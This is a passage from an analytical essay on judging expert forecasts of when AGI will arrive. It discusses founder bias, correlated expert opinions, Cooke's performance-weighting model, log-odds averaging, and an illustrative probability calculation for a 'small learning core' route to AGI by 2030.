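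Classifying Chollet as a hedgehog or a fox from his interviews is guesswork, since the categories overlap even in Tetlock's data. He sounds like a hedgehog when he says he expects a short program to explain intelligence, with the scientific method as a model. But he also gives his own lab low odds and has changed his date when models surprised him, and hedgehogs are supposed to do neither.

In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs. He accepted that they are bad at predicting events, but argued that their few firm principles are better for predicting the effects of a particular action. His main example was Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would lead to stagflation.

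Cochrane chose hedgehogs who turned out to be right, the kind of selection Denrell and Fang warn about, but his distinction is still useful here. The claim that the learning core is small is about what would work if somebody built it, and a deep principle could help with that. When AGI arrives depends on funding, chips, luck and what thousands of other people do, so Chollet's big idea should carry more weight on the core's size than on timing.

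### What specialists know

AI specialists, however, may have evidence that generalists lack, such as unpublished results or failed methods that never appeared in a paper. The best reason to listen to them is probably the 2022 tournament, in which specialists underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did.

People often cite studies of superforecasters to argue the opposite. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb (2022), found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups directly. The best one found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well, and an unpublished extension of another study found that crowds of forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

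Arb also disputes the popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The winning forecasts came from an algorithm that weighted and adjusted the forecasts of many people, few of whom were superforecasters. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, has confirmed that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Arb thinks expertise may be especially valuable in machine learning, where forecasters must understand the technical details, but gives this only a 40% probability.

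Most of this research covers short periods. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions that made superforecasters famous usually ran for a month to a year. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports that the economist Marco Del Negro analyzed 40 years of professional economic forecasts and found that the forecasters were fairly accurate in the near term but overconfident a year or two ahead. An AGI forecast for 2030 extends more than two years ahead.

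A sensible compromise is to rely on specialists for evidence, such as which experiments worked, but to be more sceptical of the dates they predict from it.

### Founders and their own companies

Founders have reasons to predict success whether or not it is likely. Suppose 90% of founders whose approach will work publicly predict that it will, and 75% of founders whose approach will fail make the same prediction. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so hearing the prediction should raise a 25% estimate of success to only about 29%. The founder may still be sincere, since people who doubt an approach seldom start a company to pursue it.

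Audiences encourage overconfident and extreme predictions. Robin Hanson, also replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argues that organisations often prefer overconfident managers, because managers who promise too much push their teams harder. Denrell notes that television rewards outrageous predictions about sport whether or not they are right.

Researchers can look for the effect by surveying insiders separately from everyone else. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed employees of AI companies separately from economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. But a gap between such groups is hard to interpret, because employees also know more about what their companies are building.

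Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Chollet's estimate of 10 to 15% for Ndea is more believable than a founder's 90% would be. But some investors like a long shot with an enormous payoff, so even a low number may help raise money. Critics also have interests, since a researcher who has said for a decade that neural networks will fail has a reputation to protect.

### When several experts agree

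Suppose Chollet, Carmack and Karpathy each have a ratio of 1.67, the value for three hits in four. If they reached their views independently, multiplying the three ratios raises the probability from 25% to 61%. But they have watched the same advances in machine learning and know many of the same arguments. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the three opinions count as about 1.4 independent ones by the earlier formula, and the probability rises only to 40%. If two of them copied the third, it rises to 36%. They also mean different things by a small core, so they don't fully agree.

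An expert who has the same record as a supporter but denies that a small core exists has a ratio of 0.6, which exactly cancels the supporter's ratio. Anyone who counts Carmack's view should therefore also count Hanson's.

Good evidence supports checking one expert's forecast against those of others. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment. The average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. An expert who disagrees with the rest may still be right, but we need to know what they have seen that the others haven't.

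### Changes of mind

Some forecasters revise their AGI dates several times a year. They may be responding well to evidence, or their method may be so unstable that any news changes the forecast. There are two rough tests for telling which.

One way to judge a forecaster is to measure how much their probability moves over time. If they start at probability p and use evidence properly, the squared changes should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a forecaster who starts at 30%, that limit is 0.21. Each move between 30% and 50% adds 0.04, so six moves add 0.24, which is over the limit before the question is resolved. One forecaster could exceed the limit by bad luck, but a group that regularly does so is reacting to noise.

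The other test is whether a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction. Good forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it now. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that each one was too small. Chollet moved his date earlier in August 2025 and again in September 2026, but two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

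Neither test works if the forecaster changes the question or the method between forecasts. The AI Futures Project has done both, replacing time horizons with coding uplift and moving from one milestone to another. This was probably an improvement, but part of the change in its dates came from the model and not from events. Revisions are easiest to trust when the forecaster says beforehand what evidence would change the date and by how much.

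### Weighting experts by performance

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which researchers have used for volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear safety, sets the weights with a test:

1. Ask each expert about quantities from their field whose true values the organiser knows and the experts don't.
2. For each quantity, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high.
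3. Count how often the truth falls below the low value, between the low and middle values, between the middle and high values, and above the high value. A calibrated expert should get about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. Calculate how probable a mismatch at least this large would be for a calibrated expert. This is the calibration score.
5. Multiply it by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and weight the expert's real forecasts by the product. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

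With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 has a calibration score of about 0.10. An expert with counts of 6, 4, 5 and 5, whose ranges were much too narrow, scores about 0.00001. If they are equally informative, the first expert gets more than 7,000 times the weight of the second.

This harsh treatment seems to work. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. When they randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, they couldn't reproduce the gaps between good and bad experts. Some people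 are therefore better at this than others, which tempers Denrell's pessimism.

Calleo notes that critics object to the scoring rule and to how much the weights depend on the choice of test questions. That choice is the main difficulty for AGI. An expert can easily give 5%, 50% and 95% dates for its arrival, but there are no past AGI arrivals to test them on. The organiser would have to ask about something like benchmark scores or company revenues, and accuracy on those questions may not carry over to AGI.

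Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve this. Calleo shows that if every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions gives no more information than about 15 independent ones. One surprise, such as reasoning models arriving early, could shift all the answers in the same direction and give a well-calibrated expert a terrible score.

### Averaging log-odds

If we have no usable test, we can pool the forecasts with equal weights. Many forecasters average log-odds instead of probabilities. They convert each probability to ln(p / (1 − p)), take the mean and convert back. This gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, on the theory that they usually have a reason for their confidence.

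When experts disagree sharply, the combined forecast depends heavily on how their estimates are averaged. Suppose three experts give AGI by 2030 a chance of 30%, 40% and 0.01%. The average probability is 23%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3%. If the third expert has found a proof that AGI is impossible with today's chips, 3% may be too high, but if he just likes to sound certain, his forecast has wrongly outweighed two reasonable ones. On a forecasting site with hundreds of settled questions, the organisers could check whether he deserves that influence, but they can't do so for a single event that hasn't happened.

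*Average probabilities, not log odds* points out another problem with averaging log odds, which makes it awkward for combining forecasts of dates. Suppose we divide the future into three periods, up to 2030, from 2031 to 2040, and later or never. Three experts each give 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives each period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, when the total should be 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability for the period up to 2030 depends on how we divided the later years.

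Both kinds of average ignore the probability the experts started from. In an example from the same essay, two experts with independent evidence each arrive at 25%. If both started at 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and their combined evidence justifies a probability of 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and their combined evidence justifies 50%. Either average would give 25% in both cases.

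Commenters on the essay replied that averaging log-odds has done better than averaging probabilities on Metaculus, and that this should settle which method to use. That's a fair argument for questions like those on Metaculus, but for AGI it is safer to report both averages, since a large gap between them shows that one or two extreme opinions are driving the result. Choosing which forecasters to include may also help. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* mentions a study of 90 data sets in which a selected group did slightly better than the whole crowd.

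### The size claim and the date together

The following probabilities are illustrative:

- 35% that existing methods, improved in the usual way, produce AGI by 2030.
- 50% that a very small core exists. This is more than the testimony above supports, so it has to rest partly on the biology and the experiments.
- 15% that somebody finds the core by 2030 and gets AGI from it in time, if it exists.

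Call these E, S and F. The chance of getting AGI from a small core by 2030 is S × F, or 7.5%. If the two routes are independent,

P(AGI by 2030) = E + (1 − E) × S × F = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.075 ≈ 40%.

The possibility of a small core therefore raises the chance of AGI by 2030 by about five percentage points. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low value: total | High value: total | Effect of adding ten points |
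|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods succeed (35%) | 15%: 21% | 55%: 58% | 9.3 points |
| A very small core exists (50%) | 10%: 36% | 90%: 44% | 1 point |
| Somebody finds it in time (15%) | 5%: 37% | 40%: 48% | 3.3 points |

The chance that existing methods succeed matters by far the most. Whether a small core exists matters least, and even being certain that it does would raise the total only to 45%. Someone who wants a better estimate for 2030 is better off spending most of their time on trends in current systems and very little on Kolmogorov complexity.

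The chance that someone finds the core deserves more attention than the chance that it exists. Chollet's 10 to 15% estimate of Ndea's chance of success already includes the possibility that no such core exists. If there is a 50% chance that one does, his figure implies a 20 to 30% chance of success given that it exists. Other labs are also looking, which raises the chance that someone finds it, but Chollet didn't clearly say that success meant AGI by 2030. Using 30% for F gives a total of 45%.

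The routes probably aren't independent, because if AI speeds up research, it helps both. Suppose research is equally likely to go fast or slow. In the fast case, E is 60% and F is 27%, and in the slow case they are 10% and 3%. The averages are the same as before, but the total falls to 38% because the core tends to be found when existing methods are about to succeed anyway. Whatever the relationship between the two routes, these inputs can't give a total below 35% or above 42.5%.

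Metaculus forecasters were predicting AGI by any route, so their estimate, roughly 30% by 2030 judging by the February figures, already includes the chance of a surprising discovery. Taking E from Metaculus and then adding another five points for the small core would count it twice.

A correct forecast of the date would be only weak evidence for the size claim. With the same numbers, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 45% if a small core exists and 35% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If AGI arrives by 2030 and we learn nothing about how it works, the probability that a small core exists should rise only from 50% to 56%.
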